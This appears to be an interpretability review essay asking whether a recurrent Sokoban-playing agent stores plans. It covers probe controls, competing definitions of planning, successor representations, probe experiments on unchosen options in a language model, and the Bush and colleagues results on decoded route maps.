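A control task has to match the shortcut a probe might take, which in a board game could be a square's location rather than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state is. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Every probe in the main results did better than its control. For a probe that predicts where a Sokoban agent will push a box, one could shuffle each square's labels among different boards. A probe that had learned only that boxes on the top row never move up would then score just as well on the shuffled labels.

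Another control is to probe layers that have not been trained. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on a version of ELMo with untrained upper layers, against 97.2% and 96.6% on the two trained layers, so training barely affected accuracy. Description length separated the networks more clearly. In a similar comparison, Voita and Titov's probes scored 97.8% on the first trained layer and 95.7% on the untrained one, but the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

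Chung and colleagues did not include an untrained network, which would be a valuable comparison. One could feed the boards from a trained DRC's games to a randomly initialised DRC and give the resulting hidden states to the predictor. Like a trained DRC, an untrained one keeps the layout of the board, mixes information from neighbouring squares and retains traces of earlier boards. If its hidden states helped the predictor as much as the trained agent's, the gain would not come from anything the agent had learned, whether plans or useful features.

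The two predictors in each comparison should also be equally powerful, but those of Chung and colleagues were not. The predictor that received hidden states had an additional convolutional encoder, and its transformer received more items. The additional encoder also skipped the averaging steps that blurred the picture of the board. Part of the gain could therefore come from a larger network and less blurred input. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving both probes inputs of the same size, with zeros in place of the missing activations. For Sokoban, it would be better still to send a second copy of the board through the additional encoder, because an encoder that receives only zeros does no useful computation.

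Pimentel and colleagues object to the preference for simple probes that underlies much of this work. A probe's loss can never be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. They see no difference between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned to compute it. They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, given that memory is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a high score on a control task, which uses random labels, must be due to the probe alone.

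The objection is correct if the aim is to measure how much information there is. For IMPALA, however, we know the answer without training a probe, because the hidden layer adds no information to what is on the board. An ideal predictor would show how the agent behaves in Sokoban, but not what its hidden layer has already computed. Pimentel and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about language and recommend studying how easy information is to extract. They say nobody had yet defined this ease rigorously, except possibly Xu and colleagues.

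Their argument exposes a risk in using only linear probes. On a harder task, identifying which word in a sentence another word depends on, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe scored 89.0% and a larger network 93.9%. The simple probe may miss some of what ELMo represents about sentence structure. Similarly, a linear probe may miss a plan that an agent stores in a more complicated form. It makes sense to try probes of several sizes and report the controls for each.

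### A stored plan is also an easy feature

Better curves and controls could establish that a trained agent's hidden states make its future actions easier to learn, by how much, and whether the DRC's memory adds information that the board lacks. They could not decide between the two explanations, because both can be true. If an agent has chosen a route for a box and marked its squares in the hidden state, the predictor no longer needs to compute that route. The marks are themselves features from which future actions are easy to learn. The easier-features explanation is therefore true whenever the agent stores a plan that the predictor can decode.

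Not every feature that is easy to learn from is a plan. For example, a hidden unit that marks whether a box is stuck in a corner is easy to learn from but isn't a plan. So the disagreement is about which such features the hidden states contain and how the agent uses them.

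## What would count as a plan rather than a useful feature?

Whether a model-free agent stores plans depends partly on how strictly we define a plan. Researchers disagree about whether a planning agent needs a model of its environment, whether it must weigh consequences, and what its plan must cause it to do.

### Definitions of planning

Chung and colleagues define planning as interacting with a simulator or a world model to inform the choice of actions. MuZero and Thinker plan in this sense, even if their world models are inaccurate, while an agent that acts from habit does not. Chung and colleagues also class the DRC as an implicit planner. Read literally, however, their definition excludes the DRC whatever its hidden states contain, unless its weights turn out to contain a model of Sokoban that nobody trained it to learn.

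Bush and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement for an explicit model. They define an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and is influenced by them when it acts, regardless of how it makes the predictions. They point out that other fields use the term similarly. Classical AI treats planning as a search for actions that lead to a goal, and some neuroscientists define it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Bush and colleagues' definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, so it excludes an agent that used a world model to improve its policy during training and now only follows that policy.

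Evaluation is the hardest of these conditions to check. Bush and colleagues look for indirect signs, such as an agent that begins to mark a short route for a box and then replaces it with a longer one because a wall is in the way. This shows that the agent's representation of the route responds to obstacles, but a network that makes a rough first guess and refines it over several layers might look much the same.

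The definition also leaves open what form a plan takes. The obvious form is a list of which action to take at each time step, such as left, left, up, right. To test for such a list, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the DRC's action up to 10 steps ahead from all the activations in a layer. These probes did only a little better than probes on the raw observation, so the researchers rejected the idea that the agent plans this way. But the result only rules out a list that a linear probe can read.

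They found better evidence for a plan laid out on the board. Their probes read the labels for box pushes and a second set of labels, which gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square, or "never". Together, these labels form a map that can contain routes for several boxes without showing which one the agent will follow first. The predictor used by Chung and colleagues had to produce a timed list of five actions, so even a complete plan of this kind might have helped it only moderately.

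Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning by what a representation causes. They study language models, whose "actions" are tokens (words or parts of words). A model plans a token if its internal representation of that token has two effects. The representation must cause the model to produce the token at some position after the next one (forward planning), and to produce a context in which the token fits (backward planning). Given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that already represents "accountant" should continue with "an" instead of "a" because of that representation. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and this may cause it to produce "Austin" later. But it would have produced "is" anyway, so there is no backward planning.

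A similar case in Sokoban would be a box that has to go right while the player is standing to its right, so the player must first walk round it. To count as a plan, a representation of the coming push would have to cause both the walk and the push. This excludes a feature that only triggers a push when the player is already behind a box. Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires more preparation than that of Bush and colleagues, but it doesn't require the agent to have considered any alternative or predicted what the push would lead to.

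Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse when someone says that an agent has a plan: the hidden states have content about possible futures, some process builds or updates that content, and the content guides the choice. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a successful probe can at best establish the first. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes "planning-compatible representations", which a probe can detect, from "causally active planning sites", which researchers can find only by changing activations.

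### Features that predict actions without being plans

Hidden states could help a predictor in at least six ways even if the agent has no plan. The simplest is that they show how likely the agent was to choose each possible move. Suppose the goal is two squares up and two to the right on an open board. The agent gives right a probability of 0.55 and up 0.45, and moves right. It will probably move up soon, and the hidden states help a predictor forecast this because they show that up was a close second, which the chosen action alone doesn't show.

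One could test whether a representation encodes more than the next action by comparing two boards on which the agent has the same action probabilities now but takes different paths later. A plan should differ between the boards. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist for emergent planning that similarly requires the representations to predict several future steps, not just the next action. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sorts the features of language models by whether they promote the next token or a later one, and treats only those that promote a later token as candidates for planning.

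A feature may also represent where the agent is going but not how it will get there. If the goal is in the top-right corner of a 5 × 5 board, we can predict many moves up and to the right from its location alone. Putting a wall across the direct path should change a plan but not a feature for the goal's location. Hanna and Ameisen object that most earlier work on planning in language models found evidence of a goal but not of reasoning towards it.

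Features that serve the critic's value estimate can also help a predictor. On a board with one goal, for example, the value roughly indicates how far away the goal is. An experimenter can distinguish the value from a plan by reflecting the board from left to right. Every route keeps its length and reward, so the value should hardly change, while a plan should swap left and right. The features from which the network computes the value are harder to rule out, because some of them might also change when the board is reflected, such as a count of the free squares to the left of a box. To test such a feature, the experimenter would have to alter the activations and see whether the agent's moves change or only its value estimate. Both could well change, since the actor and the critic share most of the network.

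#### Successor representations

The feature that looks most like a plan is the successor representation, a stored forecast of which states the agent will visit. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed it as a representation for learning returns, on the principle that two states should have similar representations if similar states tend to follow them. It was therefore meant to be an easier feature to learn from. For a policy π, it gives the expected number of visits to each state *s′* after starting in *s*, with later visits discounted:

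$$M^\pi(s, s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, \mathbf{1}(S_{t+k} = s') \;\middle|\; S_t = s\right].$$

To get the value of *s*, the agent multiplies the reward in each state by this forecast and adds up the results:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s, s')\, R(s').$$

Suppose two corridors lead from the start to a goal G. The short one has two squares, A1 and A2, and the long one has three, B1, B2 and B3. Once in a corridor, the agent always walks on to the goal, where the episode ends. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on G, the forecasts from the first square of each corridor are:

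| From | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | B3 | G | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

The agent enters the short corridor because its forecast for that corridor is 0.81, compared with 0.729 for the long one. A probe could predict the agent's route from these forecasts, even though the agent hasn't searched for a route.

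Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, used two tests that go back to Edward Tolman's maze experiments with rodents. In one, the reward moves, say to B3. The stored forecasts then give the short corridor a value of 0 and the long one 0.81, so the agent changes its choice at once, as a planner would. An agent that had stored only values would have to relearn them by walking through the maze. In the other test, a barrier appears between A2 and G, and the agent discovers it while standing on A2. Back at the start, a planner takes the long corridor, but an agent that relies on the stored forecast for A1 walks into the dead end because that forecast still includes G.

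An agent can pass the barrier test without searching through routes when it chooses. Russek and colleagues built one variant that updates its forecasts when it chooses, and another that updates them between choices by replaying past experience. A planner may also include a successor representation. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) describes the representation as a recoding of states that can serve different kinds of learning or planning.

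These tests suit an agent that learns one maze. The DRC that Bush and colleagues studied sees any barrier on the board and had trained on 900,000 levels, so it could have learned to compute a new forecast for every board. That forecast would change when a barrier appeared, but it might still only describe what the agent was going to do anyway. Bush and colleagues trained their probes to read forecasts of where the agent will step and where boxes will go, so a high probe score fits a successor-like forecast as well as it fits a plan. Separating the two requires changing the forecast inside the network and checking whether the agent follows the new version.

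#### Beliefs and commitments

An agent that can't see everything has to remember or infer what is hidden. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst trained recurrent agents in a T-shaped maze (*Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*). A signal at the start shows whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end of the corridor, and the agent must remember it until it gets there. In agents that earned high returns, the hidden states contained a lot of information about the agent's belief, meaning the probability of each possible situation given everything it had observed.

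A predictor could use such a belief to forecast the turn at the crossroads many steps ahead. If the agent then saw that a wall blocked the upper branch, its belief about the treasure's location should remain, but any plan to take that branch should disappear. This distinction matters little in Sokoban. In the version that Bush and colleagues used, almost the only hidden quantity is the number of steps left, because unsolved episodes end at a random point between 115 and 120 steps.

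A remembered commitment is harder to classify. Suppose an agent has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and one hidden unit stores "left" until the agent is past the obstacle. The unit is about the future and controls several moves, but the agent could have chosen left by comparing the two sides or out of habit. Sion adopts a distinction from psychology between planning and intention, and the unit is certainly at least an intention. An experimenter could lengthen the left route before the agent commits and see whether the unit switches to "right". Blocking the left side afterwards would show whether the agent can reconsider. If neither change has any effect, the agent has an intention but shows no sign of evaluating it.

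### Three hard cases

In a corridor with only one way through, the agent's hidden state might carry the label "right" on every square. A probe would predict all its moves, but so would the rule "always right". Hanna and Ameisen give two similar examples, a language model that always outputs the same token and one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A planner may walk through a corridor too, so the corridor is a bad place to look for planning. It becomes informative if the experimenter sometimes puts a trap at the far end, because the agent then has to decide at the entrance whether to go in. Other steps with only one sensible move can also inflate the score of any probe or predictor.

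A memorised route is a harder case. Suppose an agent has practised one level until it always finishes with the same 30 moves. Its hidden state may contain the whole list of moves, and the list controls what the agent does. Chung and colleagues' definition excludes this agent because it consults no model, and Bush and colleagues' definition excludes it because it no longer evaluates the moves.

Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, whether the agent is planning seems to depend on how it stores the route. If each move only triggers the next one, nothing represents the last move in advance, and the agent isn't planning. But if a single unit represents the whole route and triggers every move, that unit causes both the final push and the steps that prepare for it, so it would apparently count as a plan.

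Testing on new levels prevents an agent from replaying a whole solution, but the agent may still reuse short routines. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes a mixed strategy in which a decision-maker stores chains of actions that lead from one subgoal to the next and plans only over the subgoals. A Sokoban agent might plan which box to push to which target, then walk round the box by habit.

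Suppose the hidden state holds a map that gives a direction for every square of a maze, and following these directions from any square leads to the goal. If the agent learned this map for one particular maze, the map is just its policy. But if the agent computes the map for each new maze by starting at the goal and working outwards, pointing each square towards a neighbour closer to the goal, it is planning in the ordinary sense. Russek and colleagues class a closely related method, value iteration, as model-based. The two maps could be identical, so no probe could tell them apart, and one would have to find out how the network produces them.

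A map of preferred directions also fits badly with the idea that a plan is a sequence, because it contains no particular route until someone picks a starting square. The map has an arrow wherever the agent could stand, while a chosen route leaves most squares empty. This difference makes the label "never" valuable in the probes of Bush and colleagues. A probe that correctly predicts "never" for a free square next to the route has detected something more specific than general directions to the goal.

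### Matched situations

Most of these tests compare two situations that differ in one respect. To test for a plan, the most useful pair has the same next action but different later ones. Suppose the player is pushing a box right along a corridor on two boards. The next three moves are the same on both, but at the end of the corridor the box has to go up on one board and down on the other. If the hidden states at the first push already encode which way the box will turn, they contain more than the next action.

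The boards must differ somewhere, though, and the hidden states might only record that difference. If one board has an opening above the corridor and the other has one below it, a simple description of the walls is enough to predict the turn. A better test gives both boards both openings and places a wall further on that makes one opening useless. The agent then has to work out what the wall implies for the box. It is still necessary to compare the probe with one trained on the raw board.

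Because the DRC has memory, we can make a stricter comparison between two runs that reach the same board, one in which the agent stood still at the start of the level and one in which it didn't. If the agent makes the same move from that board in both runs but different moves later, the difference must come from its memory, although the memory could still hold only a bare commitment.

Another kind of pair changes a route that the agent does not take. The agent's moves stay the same, so they can't show whether it noticed the change. If its hidden states still show whether the rejected route would have worked, the agent may have considered that route. This bears directly on whether the agent evaluates routes, because comparing two routes requires some information about both. Language models apparently keep this sort of information, since *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu,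 Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that the models tested preserved information about correct continuations they didn't use. Sion's experiments show that such a finding can easily mislead.

### Sion's search for unchosen options

Sion gave the language model Gemma-4-31B-it small route-finding problems as text. Two first moves, A and B, lead into separate branches, and the rewards at the ends determine which move is better. The model answers only "A" or "B". A probe has to identify a state on the branch that the model is about to reject, using the activations from just before the answer.

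The original target was the last state on the rejected branch. In an early check, Sion noticed that this state always had the lowest reward printed in the problem, so a program could have found it without following any route. The new target was the second state on that branch.

Sion preregistered the main test, fixing the probe and the criterion for success before looking at the test data. The two problems in each pair had different rejected branches, and the probe succeeded only if it picked the correct state out of six for both. Random guessing would succeed on about 2.8% of pairs. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline that received seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, succeeded on 19.5%.

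At first, the probe couldn't reliably identify even states that the problem named explicitly, because it represented each candidate label out of context. When Sion instead represented the labels by the model's activations at the point where it read them, the score rose to 0.688. But each problem had only two states at the relevant depth, one on each branch, so identifying the chosen state was enough to find the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 0.818, higher than the probe's score.

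For the repaired test, Sion gave the rejected branch two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two problems in each pair had these continuations swapped, while the model's choice, the candidate labels and the activations that represented the labels stayed the same. A probe that used only these would give the same answer to both problems, and since the correct answer changed, it would be right only half the time. To do better, the probe needed information about the rejected branch from the activations just before the answer.

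The probe for the rejected branch was correct on 0.521 of individual problems, which is not significantly better than 0.5 (p = 0.18). The same kind of probe identified the continuation of the chosen branch with an accuracy of 0.756, so it could read at least some information about routes. Accuracy on the rejected branch rose to 0.703 when the lines that differed came before the labels, but the activations for the labels could then differ too.

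Sion also corrected the success measure before collecting the data. The original plan was to count a pair as a success if both answers were right, and to treat 0.25 as chance. But a simulated decoder that had no information about the correct answers, and always gave opposite answers to the two problems, got half the pairs right and passed this test every time. Sion switched to accuracy on individual problems, so the 0.521 is not comparable with the 0.020 from the preregistered test, which required two correct answers, each chosen from six candidates.

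This is a single-author preprint about one language model, and the repaired test was exploratory. Sion stresses that the test's null result does not show that the model lacks representations of the options it rejects. A different probe might find them, and the effect might be too small for a test of this size to detect. Sion decided against a confirmatory test with about 600 groups of problems because it would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed. None of the experiments tested whether the model builds up representations of routes step by step, or whether such representations influence its choice.

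The problem of elimination also arises in Sokoban. If a box can pass an obstacle on only two sides, a probe that detects the chosen side can also be used to identify the rejected one. With four boxes and four targets, knowing where three of the boxes will end up is enough to work out the target for the fourth. A test for rejected routes would need at least two rejected routes, and would have to vary which of them works while the agent's own route stays the same.

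## What can be read from the hidden states of a Sokoban agent?

Guez and colleagues judged whether an agent plans by its behavior because they doubted that a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They reasoned that an agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data and perform better with more time to compute.

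The DRC did all of this. After training on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) had a solve rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer and one tick. DRC(3,3) had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Standing still at the start also helped on average across five networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium levels.

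*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that six thinking steps raised the success rate of a newly trained DRC(3,3) by 4.7%, with a larger gain on levels with long solutions. In levels where placing the first box too soon can block the rest, the network without thinking steps put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

The same network sometimes "paces", walking in a circle back to an earlier position, before it makes a push that it can't undo. The plans that probes read from its hidden states changed 60% faster during these cycles than at other times. The researchers then trained a DRC that could stand still for a slightly smaller penalty than moving. It replaced some of its pacing with standing still but spent the same total number of steps on the two, which suggests that the agent benefits from the extra time rather than the walking.

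None of this settles what the network computes. Suppose the DRC had no plan and used its ticks only to work out which squares the player can reach, which boxes are stuck and which targets are still free. It would still need several ticks, because information takes time to cross the board, and it would play better if it could finish before its first push. It would also do well on new levels, since these facts matter in every level. It could even learn to pace, because walking about harmlessly until its description of the board is complete would help it ruin fewer levels and earn more reward. The gains from extra time therefore show only that three ticks are often too few.

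### Two questions about every square

Bush and colleagues decided what a plan might look like before they searched for one. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends only on the squares around it, and the DRC keeps a separate set of activations for each square. The DRC might therefore naturally store a plan square by square, with the activations for each square holding that square's part of the plan. So for every square they asked the two questions described earlier, one about the agent's steps and one about box pushes.

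As an example of the resulting labels, consider an open room with three rows and four columns. The player stands at the left end of the middle row with a box directly to its right, and the target is in the top right corner. The shortest solution is right, right, down, right, up. The first two moves push the box to the right end of the middle row, the next two bring the player directly below it, and the last pushes it up onto the target. If the agent plays this solution, the labels at the start are as follows. The first entry in each cell is the side from which the agent will next enter the square, the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square, and a dash means "never".

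| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| **Middle row** | – / – | left / right | left / right | below / up |
| **Bottom row** | – / – | – / – | above / – | left / – |

The player's square has two dashes because the player never returns to it. After the first move, the labels in column 2 of the middle row also change to "never", so the map always describes future moves.

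The player can also solve the level by a longer route, going underneath the box, pushing it up into the top row, then walking round and pushing it right along that row. The starting board is the same, but the push labels would be "up" on the box's square, "right" on the two squares to the left of the target, and "never" on the rest of the middle row. The map therefore shows which route the agent will take.

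A probe that sees only what is on one square of the raw board must give the same answer for every plain floor square. Nine of the twelve squares are plain floor, and the agent will step on four of them and never on the other five. If a probe can distinguish those four from the other five using the network's activations at each square, the activations must contain information that isn't in the square's own contents.

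### How well the probes did

The agent that Bush and colleagues studied solves 97.3% of unseen levels from the standard test set. They trained the probes on about 106,600 boards from 3,000 episodes of the agent's play and tested them on another 1,000 episodes from different levels. They trained separate probes for each of the three layers, using the activations after the last tick of a move. Besides the 160-weight probes that read a single square, they trained probes with 1,440 weights that read a 3 × 3 patch.

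Most squares have the label "never", so accuracy would make almost any probe look good. Bush and colleagues instead calculated an F1 score for each of the five possible answers and averaged them, which is called macro F1. A probe that always answered "never" would score just under 0.2. Averaging the scores that they list for each answer gives:

| Probe reads from | Agent's next step, one square | Agent's next step, 3 × 3 | Next box push, one square | Next box push, 3 × 3 |
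|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a blog post that summarises the research, contrasts the hidden-state scores with the raw-board scores of 0.2 and 0.25. This comparison overstates the hidden states' advantage, because one square of the raw board contains almost no information about its surroundings, while the activations at that square already draw on the whole board. Using a 3 × 3 patch doubles the raw-board score, but a gap of about 0.4 remains. The hidden-state probes gain little from the larger patch, so most of the information they use is stored at the square itself.

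However, all the raw-board probes are linear. A deep convolutional network trained on the same boards might predict the labels much better, and its score would show how hard the labels are to work out from the board alone. The gap in the table shows that the DRC has done a computation that small linear probes cannot do, but not that this computation was planning.

When Bush and colleagues tested whether probes could predict only that the agent would enter a square or push a box off it, ignoring the direction, the scores rose only a little. So the network represents directions too, and not just a rough region in which the agent will be active. They also tested whether probes could predict the direction in which the agent will leave a square and the direction from which a box will arrive. These labels describe the same future moves, but the small probes predicted them less well, particularly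 for the agent. In Sokoban, a box leaves a square when the player steps onto it, so the labels that were easier to predict, for the agent entering a square and a box leaving it, also fit the rules of the game more closely.

The probes in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* gave similar results on hard levels. They scored 0.86 for box pushes and 0.72 for the agent's steps, and predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Bush and colleagues also found fewer mistakes in the box routes than in the agent's route. Most of the mistakes in the agent's route were about how it walks when it isn't pushing a box, and they usually disappeared later in the episode. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network works out the box routes first and then adds the walking where needed.

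These results count against the simplest form of the easier-features explanation, that the hidden states contain only facts about the present arrangement, such as which boxes are free to move. A linear probe probably could not combine such facts at a single square to predict the direction of a push 50 steps away. But the scores don't rule out a successor-like forecast that the agent never uses. To test whether the agent uses it, Bush and colleagues changed the map by adding the probes' weights to the hidden state.

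### A map is hard to turn into a list of moves

Probes on the agent's activations predicted its action up to ten steps ahead only slightly better than the same probes on the raw board. This may seem odd, since other probes can read much of the agent's future from the same activations.

Getting the next moves from the map takes more steps than getting them from the list. In the example, one has to find the player, look for a neighbouring square that the agent will enter from the player's side, move there and repeat. A linear probe can't do this because it adds up evidence from each square with fixed weights, while the squares that matter change with the player's position.

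The order of the moves can be harder still to recover. Suppose the player stands in a corridor between two boxes, and each box has a target directly behind it. The agent can play left, right, right or right, left, left. Both sequences push the boxes to the same places, so the push labels are identical. The maps differ only at the player's starting square, which the agent re-enters from the left in the first case and from the right in the second. With four boxes and longer walks, the map may leave the order unclear, since it records only the next visit to each square.

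The two kinds of probe also had very different amounts of training data per weight. A probe for single squares has 160 weights and gets 64 examples from every board, or about 43,000 examples per weight. A probe for future actions reads a whole layer and has 10,240 weights, but it gets only one example per board, or about ten per weight. Some of the future-action probes' poor performance may therefore come from a lack of data, which is another reason not to rule out a stored list.

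This may explain why the DRC's hidden states helped only moderately in the experiments by Chung and colleagues. If their DRC stored a map, the predictor had to learn from at most 50,000 examples how to trace a route through it, whereas it could mostly copy MuZero's list. Given this difference in format, we would expect a large gain for MuZero and a modest one for the DRC even if both agents had equally complete plans.

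However, the small gain may reflect a plan that was not fully developed as much as an awkward format. The predictor was not linear, so it could in principle have learned to trace routes in a way that a linear probe can't. Chung and colleagues' DRC also had only a tenth as much training as Bush and colleagues' agent. In that agent, probe scores were still somewhat below their final level after 50 million transitions, so a DRC with half that training probably had a less complete map.

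The failure to predict visits to the blue square is also puzzling. In Bush and colleagues' agent, 32 activations at a square are usually enough to predict whether the agent will step on it again, though not how soon. Either the younger agent lacked this information, or the predictor failed to combine it with the picture. Training single-square probes on the agents that Chung and colleagues used could show which explanation is right. High scores would mean that the hidden states contained the plan but the predictor couldn't make good use of it.

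### How the decoded routes form

The map becomes more accurate as the agent computes. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and read the map after each one. They compared each version with what the agent did later, and the match improved over the 15 ticks in all three layers. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* also reports that the decoded plan became longer and more accurate with thinking time.

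*Interpreting planning in model-free RL* argues that one would expect these rising scores from a planner, but not from an agent that only looks up remembered solutions. That is fair, but the scores would also rise over the same ticks if the network were still computing a description of the board. And since the agent's moves depend on its hidden state at the end of the waiting period, a later hidden state will tend to predict them better than an earlier one, whatever it represents. The rising scores are therefore only weak evidence for planning.

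The way the routes grow is more informative. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the routes are easy to see, and drew the decoded box pushes at each tick. In some levels a route grew from a box towards a target, in others it grew backwards from a target towards a box, and sometimes the two parts met in the middle. Several routes could also grow during the same tick, whereas an ordinary search program extends one position at a time. Bush and colleagues describe the process as a parallel search in both directions.

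The paper shows five examples of each pattern and describes this evidence as qualitative, so it is unclear how often the routes form in this way. The architecture also partly explains the patterns. Convolutional layers pass information from each square to its neighbours, so any feature that depends on distance from a box or a target will spread outwards from it. A feature that marks which squares a box can reach would also grow forwards from the box, but it would spread in every open direction, while the decoded arrows mostly form connected paths linking particular boxes to particular targets.

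#### Corridors of different lengths

Another test measured how much computation the agent needs. Each level has a corridor with one box and one target at the far end. A second target lies on the entrance square, with a second box right next to it and the player next to that box. The agent has to push the second box out of the way. Pushing it onto the entrance target is a tempting first move, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable.

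Bush and colleagues made 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths. For corridors of two squares, the agent solved at least half the levels without any thinking steps. It needed two thinking steps to do this for corridors of ten squares, and three for corridors of 14.

The result fits planning, because a search that works backwards from the far end would take longer in a longer corridor. But a simple warning that something at the far end is unfinished would also take longer to arrive. Without the DRC's shortcut for spreading averages and maxima, a signal can travel at most nine squares per move. The agent could have learned to keep the entrance clear whenever such a warning arrives, without working out a route.

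The decoded maps make the planning interpretation more convincing. In five of the longest corridors, the map at first showed the agent stepping onto the near box's square and pushing the box onto the target. Over the following steps, a path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the planned first move changed to pushing the box aside. If the hidden state held only a warning, it would not need to encode directions along the corridor. However, the maps show only that the path appeared before the first move changed, not that it caused the change.

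#### Changing a route

If the agent evaluates its plans, it should drop bad ones. In one level, the decoded map first showed a box going down a short corridor to a target. The agent couldn't have completed this route because the box would have blocked its way to the square it next had to push from. Within a few ticks, the map showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the map first showed two boxes going to the same target, but one of them could reach only that target. The map then changed to show the other box going elsewhere.

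Both changes suggest that the network checks whether its routes will work, but they could also occur if it made a rough first guess and then refined it. For example, two routes that end at the same target might suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. Whether this counts as evaluation depends on how strictly the term is defined, but it involves less than predicting the outcomes of several plans and choosing the best.

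*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which means generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. The researchers found strong evidence for a plan but little for search. They saw the network replace one route with another, but never found two complete plans represented at the same time, and a probe for the value of each plan failed. The benefit from thinking time also did not depend on how many positions a standard search program had to examine in a level. They hold this conclusion with low confidence, since the network might search in a way that their probes missed. Settling the question would require studying the weights that update the routes, as Taufeeque and colleagues later did with their path channels.

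Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during play. In all five examples where a new wall blocked a planned route, the map switched to another route over the next few steps. A planner would do this, but so would a network that encodes the new board from scratch.

Removing a wall to open up a shorter route is a more revealing test. The map switched to the better route in three of the five examples. If the hidden state only described the present board, the map should have changed every time. In the other two, the network seems to have kept a route it had worked out earlier, as one would expect if it stored a plan. Bush and colleagues suggest that it may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for improvements. These two cases are some evidence against the idea that the agent keeps searching for the best plan, but they are among the better evidence that it stores one. The test covered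 only five levels, so it would be worth repeating on hundreds and checking whether the agent follows the old route when the map still shows it.

In another test, Bush and colleagues removed the player from the board. The map still filled with routes from boxes to targets, though in some levels the routes later disappeared. They can't be accurate forecasts of behaviour, because without a player there is no behaviour. The result could equally mean that the network plans whenever boxes and targets are present, or that it recognises the natural route for a box, as it might recognise a box in a corner. The second interpretation is close to what the easier-features explanation claims.

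### The map and the benefit from thinking develop together

If the agent uses the map to plan, the map should appear in training at about the same time as the agent starts to benefit from thinking steps. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million transitions for the first 50 million. They trained new probes for each copy, since the labels depend on how that copy behaves. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each copy could solve only with five thinking steps.

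Copies with higher probe scores also solved more extra levels. This correlation was strong, and it held for the probes on every layer. Copies whose maps became more accurate over the 15 ticks of the thinking steps also tended to gain more from those steps.

The correlation between probe scores and the benefit from thinking is only limited evidence of planning, because all 50 copies come from one training run in which the agent was getting better at nearly everything. Any two abilities that improve over the same period will be correlated, even if they are unrelated. Probes trained to detect whether a box is stuck might show just as strong a correlation with the benefit from thinking, and the easier-features explanation would then account for the result equally well. Early copies may also get low probe scores partly because they play erratically, which makes their future moves hard to predict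 from anything.

The correlation might not last through the rest of training, either. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, probably because the network had learned to solve more of the medium levels without waiting. In Bush and colleagues' agent, the probe scores continued to improve slightly after 50 million transitions. If that agent's benefit on medium levels also shrank, the two measures would have moved in opposite directions, but this would not have been evidence against planning. A better test would be to train many agents to the same success rate and check whether those with more accurate maps gain more from extra time.

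### AI research agents look for the same plan

In October 2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* used the work of Bush and colleagues to test AI systems as researchers. It gave six language-model agents the game of Sokoban and an agent trained to play it, and asked them whether such trained agents form internal plans. The language-model agents ran their own experiments in a shared environment called Station, without internet access. Before the runs, the study divided the original results into 11 findings: four about probing, four about how plans form and change, and three about interventions.

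Station recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings (75.8%) over three runs. It did best on the probing results but never found the bidirectional search that Bush and colleagues had inferred from watching the decoded routes grow. The other AI systems in the comparison recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% of the findings, almost all of them about probing.

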